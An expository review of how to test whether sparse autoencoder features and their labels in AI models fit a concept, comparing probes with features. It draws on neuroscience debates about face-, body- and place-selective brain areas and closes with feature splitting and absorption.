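Setting the threshold at 5 solves the precision problem but lowers recall, which was already incomplete. The feature doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but a different feature does. When the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature usually fires only on the second.

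Other labels are wrong however strongly the feature activates. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature was accurately labelled "mentions of living rooms" and had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

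### Testing features against human annotations

One way to find such misses is to start from examples that people have already annotated. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds, annotated for 312 attributes such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and photographs of everyday scenes, annotated for 80 kinds of object. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on the activations of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They then calculated the F1 score between each human concept and each feature, counting a feature as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

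They also looked for groups of features to join with "or", as in the earlier rule "A or B". Their procedure first picks the feature that best matches the concept, using a version of F1 that favours precision because later features can add recall. It then sets aside the images that feature covers, picks the feature that best matches the rest, and repeats until another feature no longer raises the group's F1. Groups of up to three features matched the annotations better than the best single feature for every type of sparse autoencoder they tried. When they allowed up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer.

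Combining the features with the highest individual scores worked much worse than choosing a group step by step, because the highest-scoring features tend to cover the same images. For one dictionary of 2,048 features trained on everyday scenes, the ten highest-scoring features together scored 0.16, while a group chosen step by step scored 0.40. Both scores are improvements over an untrained dictionary of the same size. Klotz and colleagues subtract that baseline because a larger dictionary has more features that could match a concept by chance.

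On the bird photographs, every dictionary did much worse than linear probes trained on the same activations. The activations therefore contained information about the attributes, but no small group of features isolated it.

A feature can also match an annotation because it detects something that usually appears with the concept. For "sports ball", the four images that most strongly activated one matched feature were all about tennis, and one had no visible ball. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit one thing at a time. If they removed an umbrella from a street scene, for example, a feature that detects umbrellas should switch off.

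The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. With Top-K dictionaries trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs, the match with annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Choosing a dictionary by F1 score alone would have selected one whose features tracked the attributes less well. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, though the best size depended on the vision model and the type of sparse autoencoder.

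Klotz and colleagues also checked the features matched to things they had not edited. These features still switched on or off in 12% of cases for everyday scenes and 21% for birds. The researchers consider these rates low, and faulty edits may explain part of them, but either would be a high error rate for an alarm that relied on these features.

### Plausible labels from random networks

A label can describe a feature accurately even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each dictionary. To score a label, the researchers marked certain tokens in a text and asked the language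 model to judge, from the label, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. The scores fell to about chance only in a control where each token got new random numbers every time it appeared. This suggests that the random models' good labels come from features that pick out single words. A network with random weights still gives the word "papers" the same starting numbers each time, so a feature can pick out that word and be correctly labelled "the word 'papers'". Bricken and colleagues had earlier found many such single-word features in a small model with shuffled weights, along with others they could not interpret.

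Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores did not show when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random models, features with accurate labels mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained models, some features with accurate labels responded to many different words, and features generally became less tied to single words in later layers. It is therefore useful to check whether a feature labelled "threats" fires on threats that have no telltale words in common.

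Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made part of the sparse autoencoder random. In their main comparison, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Labels for these features scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for features from ordinary training.

These dictionaries were only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, and the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, was free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's weights at random values, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. Good labels therefore seem to depend much more on learning when features fire than on learning precise decoder directions.

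Neither group concludes that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. Heap and colleagues say only that average label scores can't show that they do, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods. The comparison with human annotations is a stricter test in one respect, since Klotz and colleagues found that its scores dropped clearly for untrained dictionaries. They did not try the comparison on an untrained vision model, so it is unclear whether it would pass Heap and colleagues' test.

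### Probes on features and probes on activations

Someone writing a rule who has labelled examples can also ignore the features' labels and train a probe on the feature activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared such probes with probes trained directly on a model's activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. Most of their results come from Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on those features.

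Trying many versions of a method and reporting the best test score can make almost any method look good. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined someone who picks a method for each dataset using separate validation data, and checked whether that person's test results improved when probes on features were among the options. They used this comparison for the first three conditions below. In the last two, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one probe on features directly with logistic regression on activations.

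| Condition | What varied | Result for probes on features |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUROC fell slightly when they were an option |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any error rate |
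| Changed inputs | 8 datasets with altered test examples, such as translations | Worse than logistic regression overall |

Averaged over the datasets, probes on features did worse than logistic regression on activations in all four difficult conditions. A sparse autoencoder computes its features from the activations and can't add information to them, so it can only help by giving the probe a more sensible set of directions to choose from. That should help most when there are few examples, but the results for scarce data show no such benefit.

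Kantamneni and colleagues read the activations at the last token only, whereas earlier work that favoured features had taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When they used the highest value on 60 of their datasets, the share on which features did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved the competing method too, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and the share dropped to 8.7%.

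Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion using ChatGPT-4o. They tested for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive or negative film reviews. Probes that used each feature's highest value over the text outperformed probes on raw activations. But the raw probes used either the last token's activations or the highest value of each activation, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that using the highest value works poorly for raw activations. Tillman and Mossing got better results with a method that required more computation. They asked the model whether a passage contained violence, for example, and trained an ordinary probe on the activations that followed the question.

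In the newest results, from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), probes on features and on raw activations both scored 92.21 out of 100 on Kantamneni and colleagues' task. A slower method, which searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each input separately instead of using an encoder, scored 92.38. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that the favourable and unfavourable studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they use different tokens, different ways of choosing features, and different baselines.

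When someone can already define and illustrate a concept, these results support starting with a probe on the activations. A probe is simpler and doesn't require a dictionary for the model. The best results for features so far either show only a slight advantage over probes or come from comparisons with weaker competitors.

### Concepts that nobody has listed

All of these comparisons start with a known concept. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, argues that the poor results all come from tasks of this kind. In other tasks, the goal is to find the concept. An auditor may want to know what is biasing a model's decisions, or a medical researcher what in a set of patient records predicts an illness. Neither can train a probe, because they don't yet know what to label.

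Kantamneni and colleagues found a small example in a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, and it fired mainly on punctuation. This led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, a difference nobody had labelled. A probe could therefore do well without detecting anything about the writing.

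They then showed that a dictionary wasn't strictly necessary. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most to punctuation. They still see an advantage in dictionaries, because a dictionary can list separately the influences that a probe may mix into one direction. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where about a quarter of the labels appeared to be wrong, a single feature did better on the mislabelled sentences than a logistic regression trained on all the labels.

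Searching for unknown concepts relies more on the labels, however, because there are no examples to check them against. The results from random networks are most relevant to this kind of search, since a convincing label may describe only a word. It is best to treat the label as a guess about what the feature detects and test it on new examples chosen to prove it wrong.

Someone writing the rule about threats could use both methods. They could train a probe on labelled threats, run it on ordinary conversations, and look up which features fire on its false alarms. If one of those features is labelled "customer complaints", they could read the messages to check the label. If the label is right, they could add complaints to the negative examples and retrain the probe.

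## Judging whether a unit stands for a category: the evidence from face, body and place areas of the brain

A label such as "customer complaints" implies that a feature responds to complaints and to little else. Neuroscientists have argued over similar claims since the 1990s, when they found a patch of human cortex that responds more to faces than to the other things they tested. They call this kind of patch category-selective. *Visual Cognitive Neuroscience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists the specificity of these regions among the debates that the discovery started. The dispute has produced several good tests of whether a label fits a unit.

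### Three early findings

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and gives one reading for each, so the unit in these studies is a voxel or a group of neighbouring voxels.

In *The Fusiform Face Area* (1997), Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun scanned 15 people while they looked at photographs of faces and common objects. In 12 of them, an area on the underside of the brain responded significantly more to faces. To test other explanations for this difference, the researchers compared faces with scrambled versions of the same pictures, which have similar amounts of light and dark, then with houses, and then with human hands. In one test, the participants had to watch for repeated pictures, which made them attend to the hands as well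 as the faces. The area responded more to faces in every comparison. Other researchers used similar comparisons to find areas for places, bodies and written words.

Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, looked at the pattern of activity across many voxels instead of the strongest response. Six people saw faces, cats, five categories of man-made objects and nonsense pictures. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a software paper that reuses the data, describes 12 runs, each with one 24-second block per category. Every category produced its own pattern, and Haxby and colleagues could still identify the category after excluding the voxels that responded most to it. Patterns within the voxels that responded most to a single category also distinguished among all the other categories.

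The area that responds most to faces also holds information about other things, such as cats. That doesn't show that the brain uses the area to recognize cats, just as a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects.

In a third line of work, researchers recorded single neurons. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, studied eight people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted deep in the temporal lobe, in areas important for memory. The researchers first showed each person a wide range of pictures, then showed them several new pictures of whatever had made a neuron fire. One neuron fired in response to very different photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston. Another fired in response to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

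Researchers now call these concept cells, and they are about as close as neuroscience has come to one unit for one concept. But researchers can show a patient only a tiny fraction of the things the patient knows, so they can't rule out that a cell also responds to something they didn't test. The Aniston neuron, for example, later turned out to also respond to Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series.

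### Damaging or stimulating a face area

A region could respond to faces without contributing to face recognition. Brain injuries and electrical stimulation can test whether it contributes, and Cocuzza, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex*, cite both kinds of evidence as support for the face area's selectivity. Some people lose the ability to recognize faces after a brain injury, a condition called prosopagnosia. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues reported in 2012 that passing a current through two face-selective sites in one patient distorted the faces the patient saw.

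Pitcher, Charles and colleagues ran a more informative experiment in 2009. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt three areas at the back of the brain, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies and objects respectively, and tested people on all three categories each time. Disrupting the face area made people worse with faces but not with bodies or objects, and disrupting the body or object area likewise made them worse only with that area's category. People would have done worse on all three tasks if the pulses had simply distracted them.

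Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, doubt that such results show that a brain area stands for a category. They argue that stimulation studies, like scanning studies, compare faces with only a few alternatives. They add that when researchers systematically test people with prosopagnosia on other kinds of object, they rarely find a deficit confined to faces. A patient who has trouble with cars or birds as well as faces has lost something needed for recognizing faces, but it may also be needed for recognizing other objects.

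Negative results are hard to interpret too. Jacques, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, recorded from more than 11,000 sites inside the brains of 140 people and argue that face-selective activity arises concurrently across this part of the brain, not in a strict sequence of stages. If so, other sites might make up for the loss of one, so a site might normally contribute even if disrupting it changes nothing.

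### From eighteen concepts to 720

Ritchie and colleagues mainly object to the choice of pictures. They first compared average fMRI responses in a face-selective region to nine face concepts and nine object concepts. The response to faces was much stronger, as usual. They then plotted all 720 concepts in the THINGS dataset in order of response and found a smooth, skewed curve with no visible boundary between faces and everything else. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included some faces, but also animals and body parts.

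The first plot could mislead. Suppose a unit's response falls in equal steps from 1 for the first concept to 0 for the last. Nine concepts drawn from across the top tenth will average about 0.95, and nine from across the bottom half about 0.25. A bar chart of the two averages would seem to show two separate groups, even though the responses fall evenly from first to last.

The smooth curve is weaker evidence than the list of ten. Few of the 720 concepts are faces, so even a unit that strongly preferred them could produce a curve with few concepts at its upper end and no obvious step. Pictures of other things may also contain faces, which would blur any boundary. Animals and body parts rank among the strongest responses, and this is better evidence against the label "faces". Comparing faces with a few household objects is a poor test of precision because it leaves out the examples most likely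 to produce false positives.

Ritchie and colleagues propose that these regions are organized around what people do, such as dealing with others, finding their way or handling objects. They call this behavioural relevance. A jogger who meets someone walking a dog may need to judge the walker's gaze, the grip on the leash, the dog's mood and how wet the grass is. These properties span faces, objects and places, and their importance changes if the jogger stops to pet the dog. If Ritchie and colleagues are right, each region should respond in a graded way to many kinds of thing, and its responses should shift with the person's goal.

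The first prediction fits both the 720 concepts and a dispute over food. Several groups had analysed thousands of everyday scenes and reported that parts of visual cortex are selective for food. But *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* (Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) suggests that those areas may respond to food because people pick it up and use it.

The evidence for the second prediction is thinner. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the THINGS participants performed only one task, so the curve might look different with another. They cite studies in which people learned to read fonts made from pictures of faces or scenes, and the pictures then produced stronger responses in areas associated with reading. But training caused this change. A more direct test would show the same people the same pictures while they pursued different goals.

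Published replies have been friendly but have raised questions that the theory leaves open. Wen and Bi (2025), in *Visual cortex through the lens of language*, agree that behaviour matters more than categories. They ask which behaviours the brain prioritises, since people do everything from eating to inventing instruments. Without an answer, almost any brain response could count as relevant to some behaviour.

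Wen and Bi's own candidate explanation is language. In one kind of experiment, nine-month-old infants see several animals, and later a new animal beside something from another category, such as a fruit. The infants treat the animals as a category if they heard a made-up noun with each one, but not if they heard tones or a phrase without a new word. Wen and Bi also cite evidence that damage to connections with the brain's language network changes responses in visual cortex. If they are right, some human categories may fit the visual system partly because people have names for them.

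Other commentators questioned how much the proposal differs from category selectivity. In reply, Ritchie and colleagues accept that the framework still needs much theoretical and experimental work.

### Networks trained only on brain responses

A broad set of images helps only if the analysis doesn't assume the categories it is meant to find. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, tried to avoid that assumption by training artificial networks to imitate parts of the brain. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes during many fMRI sessions.

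A separate network modelled each of four brain regions that earlier work had associated with faces, bodies, words and places. Each network started with random weights and learned to predict the voxels' responses from about 35,000 images, with no category labels. For every voxel, it learned which part of the image and which visual properties matter. On new images, the predictions reached about 65% of the accuracy that the noise in the scans allows. They were as accurate as predictions based on AlexNet, a network trained to classify about a million labelled images.

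To find out what the simulated voxels responded to, Khosla and Wehbe ran the networks on another collection of photographs, in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each object, part, material and texture. They kept the regions of each image that activated a voxel most strongly and compared them with the marked pixels:

IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region

IoU stands for intersection over union. For a single image it converts directly to F1, which equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU).

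The best match for the face area was "head", since the collection had no separate label for faces. For the body area it was "person", for the word area "signboard", and for the place area "window". Networks with random weights instead matched labels such as sky, grass and road, probably through colour. Random networks are therefore a more useful control here than for the label scores that Heap and colleagues examined, which were often similar for trained and random language models.

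The word "detector" could still mislead, because a voxel didn't have to match a concept closely to count as one. Khosla and Wehbe required an IoU above 0.04, which in a single image corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08. The face area's median IoU for heads was 0.125, or an F1 of 0.22. IoU scores tend to be low here, partly because the method keeps only the strongest activity and so may cover only part of a head. AlexNet's best head detector scored 0.15. The scores are good evidence that "head" fits better than the other available labels, but they don't show that it fits well.

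Khosla and Wehbe then retrained the networks for the face and body areas without any images that contained a person. The new network for the face area still responded most to heads, although its median IoU fell from about 0.13 to 0.08 and the number of voxels selective for heads fell from 2,192 to 1,935. Removing animals as well gave similar results. If the face area's responses depended only on whether a face was present, a network trained on its responses to the remaining images should have learned little about faces.

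Khosla and Wehbe conclude that the face area responds to visual patterns that are typical of faces but also occur elsewhere. Images designed to excite the retrained network's voxels contained concentric circles. They note that the brain responses used for training came from people who had seen faces all their lives, so the experiment can't show whether a brain would develop this selectivity without seeing faces.

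This resembles the dispute over whether an InceptionV1 neuron detects cats and cars or a V shape common to both. A unit can pick out faces quite well in ordinary photographs by responding to a simpler pattern, which becomes apparent when the pattern occurs without a face. People see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, and *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports that 89% of the recording sites that responded selectively to face-like objects also responded selectively to human faces.

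Khosla and Wehbe argue that if simple features explained the selectivity, their method would have found them, because its list of concepts includes textures and parts such as eyes. But the method can only return concepts on that list. If the list contains "head" but no entry for a round outline around two dark spots, the method may return "head" even when the missing description would fit better.

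A unit could respond only to faces but be useless for recognizing anyone, because it responds the same way to every face. To test whether the networks' predicted responses distinguished between people, Khosla and Wehbe trained a simple classifier to identify 20 people from each network's responses. It got 85% right with the face area's network, compared with 79% to 80% for the other three regions. A network trained specifically to recognize faces reached 96%.

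Finally, they chose no regions in advance and trained one network on 28,910 voxels from the whole ventral visual stream, the pathway along the lower part of the brain that includes most of these areas. Some units were selective for heads, signboards, skin or food, and a few for sky or windows. No unit matched any of the thousands of other concepts on the list, such as cars, doors and chairs. Khosla and Wehbe suggest that researchers may already have found all the main categories, though they note that this depends on the images, the pixel labels, the resolution of fMRI and the decision to examine one voxel at a time.

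### Several dimensions in the same voxels

Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, asked what else the most selective voxels respond to. They used four participants from the same dataset and studied the fusiform face area, a body area and a place area. Their method, non-negative matrix factorization, explains each voxel's response to an image as a sum over several dimensions:

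response of voxel *v* to image *i* ≈ *W*ᵢ₁*H*₁ᵥ + *W*ᵢ₂*H*₂ᵥ + …

*W*ᵢ₁ is how strongly image *i* activates the first dimension, and *H*₁ᵥ is how much that dimension contributes to voxel *v*. Neither can be negative. Suppose a voxel has a weight of 0.8 on a face dimension and 0.3 on a food dimension, and each picture activates the relevant dimensions with a strength of 1. The voxel's response will be 0.8 to a portrait, 0.3 to a plate of pasta and 1.1 to a picture of someone eating. Comparing its responses to faces and to other things would correctly identify it as a face voxel but miss its response to food.

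A decomposition like this can give different results depending on its random starting point. Van Dyck and colleagues therefore ran it 100 times for each area in each person, discarded unreliable runs and grouped the recurring dimensions. They matched dimensions between people by comparing responses to images that everyone had seen, and kept those with an average correlation above 0.3. This left 8 consistent dimensions in the face area, 20 in the body area and 10 in the place area, which together explained 29% to 39% of the variation in the voxels' responses.

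To label the dimensions, Van Dyck and colleagues showed 38 other people the 20 images that scored highest on each one and asked what the images had in common. A model trained on images and text then chose the suggestions that best fitted the full set of responses. The researchers treat the labels as hypotheses and left one dimension in the body area and one in the place area unnamed.

In each area, the dimension most consistent across people matched the category usually linked to that area. Others corresponded to finer distinctions, such as hands and arms in the body area, or open and enclosed scenes in the place area. Some had little to do with the area's category, such as those for food and text in the face area and for food and people in the place area. These were less consistent across people, which may be why earlier studies rarely found them.

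Weakly selective voxels at the edges of an area do not seem to explain the extra dimensions. Van Dyck and colleagues measured how strongly each voxel preferred its area's category and how far its response was concentrated on a few dimensions. If the weakly selective voxels were responsible, the two measures should rise together, but their correlation was 0.23 in the face area and close to zero in the other two. With only four participants, the study can't rule out that responses in the face area narrow modestly as selectivity rises, but the most selective voxels there still responded to the dimensions for bodies and animals.

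They also considered whether all the dimensions in an area might lie on a single scale, such as how face-like an image is. The dimensions' responses were quite similar, with cosine similarities above 0.64. After they subtracted the average response, the mean similarities fell to between −0.14 and 0.02, which they take as evidence against a single scale. But if they averaged over the area's own dimensions, as their description suggests, the subtraction alone would cause much of this drop. When *n* sets of responses of equal size add up to zero, their mean cosine is always −1 ÷ (*n* − 1), which is −0.14 for eight dimensions. The dimensions' locations are better evidence, because most formed separate clusters within an area and many reappeared elsewhere in visual cortex.

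### Where the results conflict

Khosla and Wehbe report almost exclusive selectivity for faces in an area where van Dyck and colleagues find eight dimensions. Much of this apparent conflict arises because Khosla and Wehbe assigned each voxel to the single concept that matched it best, while van Dyck and colleagues looked at everything that contributed to its response. For example, a voxel that matches "head" best can also respond weakly to food, but only van Dyck and colleagues' analysis would show the response to food.

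Haxby and colleagues' result is also compatible with there being no chair voxels, because a person or a classifier can identify a chair from a pattern across many voxels even if none of them responds most strongly to chairs. Khosla and Wehbe's search is therefore evidence against dedicated voxels for thousands of concepts, but it doesn't show whether combinations of voxels represent them.

The disagreement over food is more substantial. Khosla and Wehbe list food as a category, while Ritchie and colleagues think how people handle it is what matters. More photographs of meals won't settle this, but it would help to compare food that people pick up with food they don't, and food with similarly shaped things that they handle in the same way. Varying what participants are trying to do with the food would also help, but the Natural Scenes Dataset used a single memory task throughout.

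Both 2026 studies used that dataset, and Khosla and Wehbe used scans from all four of van Dyck and colleagues' participants. So where the studies agree, for instance that text and food affect responses in this part of the brain, their findings aren't fully independent.

Cocuzza and colleagues asked instead how a region becomes selective. Using scans of 352 people, they estimated the connections between regions while participants rested, then calculated how activity flowing along those connections would affect each target region. Activity starting in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stop for most signals from the eyes, was enough to generate selectivity for faces, places, bodies and tools, and activity from the rest of the cortex increased it. A region may therefore respond selectively because of the input it receives, even if it does little of the sorting itself. This is compatible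 with either account of what the selectivity is for.

### Applying the checks to a model's features

Someone who finds a feature labelled "threats" can begin with Ritchie and colleagues' plot, collecting several hundred kinds of message, including complaints, warnings, jokes, legal notices and film dialogue, and ranking them by the feature's average activation. Comparing threats with small talk would be far too easy a test. They can also keep the text the same and change the model's task, for example by asking it to translate, summarize or reply to a blackmail letter. If the activation changes a great deal, the feature may track what the model is doing with the letter as well as what the letter contains.

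The middle of the ranking matters as much as the top. A feature can respond most to threats and still respond to legal notices often enough to make a rule based on it unusable. Averages can hide this. If a feature is inactive for most legal notices but very active for a few, its average for legal notices will be low, but each of those few will trigger a false alarm.

Khosla and Wehbe's removal test could also be adapted to language models, although the neuroscience doesn't show how well it would work there. One could train a small network to predict the feature's activation using only text without threats, then test it on threats. If the network predicts high activations for the threats, the feature probably responds to a pattern that also occurs in harmless text, such as a demand followed by a deadline. One could check this by writing harmless messages that contain the pattern and seeing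 whether the feature fires.

If the feature came from a sparse autoencoder, the author should check that it doesn't depend on one training run. The author can follow van Dyck and colleagues by training the autoencoder several times from different random starting points and matching features by their activations on a shared set of texts. Matching by label would be misleading, because two features labelled "threats" may fire on different messages. A feature that recurs across runs is less likely to be an accident of the starting point, but it could still reflect a quirk of the training text, which every run shares.

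Pitcher and colleagues' design is a good template for a causal test. A researcher can suppress the threat feature and a complaint feature in turn, and measure each time how well the model handles both threats and complaints. If suppressing the threat feature harms performance on both equally, the label is too narrow or the intervention is too crude.

The comparison with the brain breaks down because brain recordings often combine many neurons into one unit. A voxel in the Natural Scenes Dataset is a 1.8-millimetre cube that could hold roughly a hundred thousand neurons. If some of them respond only to faces and others only to food, the voxel will appear to respond to both although no neuron does. Van Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could be more discrete at a finer scale. Electrodes inside the brain can have the same problem, because many also average the activity of very large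 numbers of neurons.

Pooling can also make a voxel look more selective than its neurons are. If every neuron in a voxel responds with a strength of 1 to faces and to one other concept, drawn from 1,000 equally common possibilities, the voxel's average response will be 1 for faces and 0.001 for each of the other concepts. The voxel will look like a nearly perfect face detector, though every neuron in it is polysemantic. Averaging could likewise hide a small group of neurons devoted to cars from fMRI, so Khosla and Wehbe's failure to find car voxels is weak evidence about whether a language model will have a feature for cars.

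In an artificial network, researchers can read every neuron separately, show it as many examples as they like and switch it off without disturbing its neighbours. When one neuron appears to respond to two concepts, the two responses can't be coming from separate neurons measured together. A sparse autoencoder's feature is more like one of van Dyck and colleagues' dimensions than like a voxel, because the feature and the dimension both come from a method that rebuilds activity from a limited number of non-negative contributions. Both therefore depend on the assumption that activity divides up in that way.

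Artificial networks also differ from the brain in how their selective units respond. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) applied a standard test for category-selective brain areas to 35 artificial networks. All the trained networks had category-selective units, and the untrained ones did not. They then compared how the brain areas and the networks' units responded to 515 photographs. The median correlation was 0.71 between the same brain area in different people, but 0.56 between brain areas and the networks' corresponding units.

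Some of the mismatches would matter to anyone who relied on the labels, because two units can pass the same test for faces and still respond differently to a photograph of a dog. The human face area responds about equally to human and animal faces, and the place area responds less when a scene contains people, but the networks' units showed neither pattern.

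## Why one concept is spread over several features

A feature can respond only to examples of its concept and still miss some of them. When Klotz and colleagues compared features with human annotations, groups of up to three features joined with "or" matched better than the best single feature. Concepts are spread over several features partly because of how researchers train dictionaries and partly because of the shape of the model's representations. Depending on the cause, adding narrower features to a rule may or may not catch the missed examples.

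### Splitting

A dictionary with room for only one threat feature has to reconstruct every threat from the same direction, so the difference between blackmail and a threat of violence stays in the reconstruction error. A larger dictionary can lower that error by giving each kind of threat its own direction. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight language model. One feature fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". To find such cases automatically, they used Gurnee and colleagues' method of probing with more and more units, and looked for a jump in F1 of more than 0.03 when they added a feature. F1 jumped for "L" when they added a second feature, but hardly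 changed for "N".

When the pieces are this easy to recognize, splitting does little harm, because a rule can join the two features with "or". But a concept may split into far more than two features. Zhang and colleagues took the set of tokens on which a letter's feature fired in a 4,000-feature dictionary. They then counted the features in a 65,000-feature dictionary for which at least half of the tokens they fired on were in that set. The median was 579 features per letter, and together they covered only 75% of the set. Up to half of each feature's tokens could lie outside the set, so joining all 579 with "or" would also cause false alarms.

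### Absorption

A larger dictionary can also keep a general feature and add more specific ones. The training objective discourages the general feature and a specific one from firing together, even on an example that fits both.

Suppose a model represents "starts with s" along a direction *s* and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction *h*, both of length 1. The token "short" produces the activation vector *s* + *h*. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, both fire with an activation of 1, and the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature activations, is 2λ. A single feature could point along *s* + *h* instead. Its direction must also have length 1, so it needs an activation of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both arrangements reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the second has the lower loss.

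For the second arrangement to work, the general feature has to stay off when the word is "short". Its encoder can do this with the weights *s* − *h*, which give 1 for a token with the activations *s* and 1 − 1 = 0 for one with *s* + *h*. The feature for "starts with s" then misses "short", and the feature for "short" carries the missing information. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

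Training can get there gradually. If the specific feature takes over a fraction δ of the general direction, the general feature still fires at 1 − δ and the cost of the token "short", in units of λ, is

cost = (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This penalty is 2 when δ is 0, 1.62 when δ is 0.5 and 1.41 when δ is 1. It keeps falling as δ rises, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the penalty falls from 2 to 1 because they allow the merged direction to be longer than the others. Top-K dictionaries have no such penalty, but firing one feature instead of two frees one of the *k* places for another feature.

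Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with artificial data. They trained a four-feature dictionary on four perpendicular properties, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second property occurred only alongside the first, the first feature stopped firing whenever the second property was present.

Absorption can also be partial. In a version where the general property varied slightly in strength, its feature usually still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1 when both properties were at full strength. The general feature switched off entirely when the general property's strength fell to 0.75. A rule with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed all of these cases. Partial absorption also occurred when the specific property appeared alone 5% of the time, with the general feature's activation falling to 0.67 whenever both properties were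 present.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letter of a word, a concept whose labels nobody could dispute. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by worked examples, and read the activations at the word itself. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the feature whose encoder weights were closest to the probe's direction. The features' average F1 varied widely between dictionaries, and no dictionary's features scored as well as the probes.

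At layer 3, the best feature for "S" had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words that start with "s" but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

The researchers then switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the part of that feature along the probe's direction, switching off the rest made no significant difference. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a feature whose label mentions only the word.

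As with feature A in the earlier example, the missing words don't appear among the passages where the "S" feature fires. A probe on the raw activations avoids the problem, since *s* + *h* has the same component along *s* as *s* alone. The same would apply to a general threat feature that stayed off for blackmail because a blackmail feature had absorbed it.

Chanin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the letter's main features fired, and one other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect than the rest. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and some for two other models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their counts are too low because the counts exclude partial absorption and cases where several features together replace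 the main ones.

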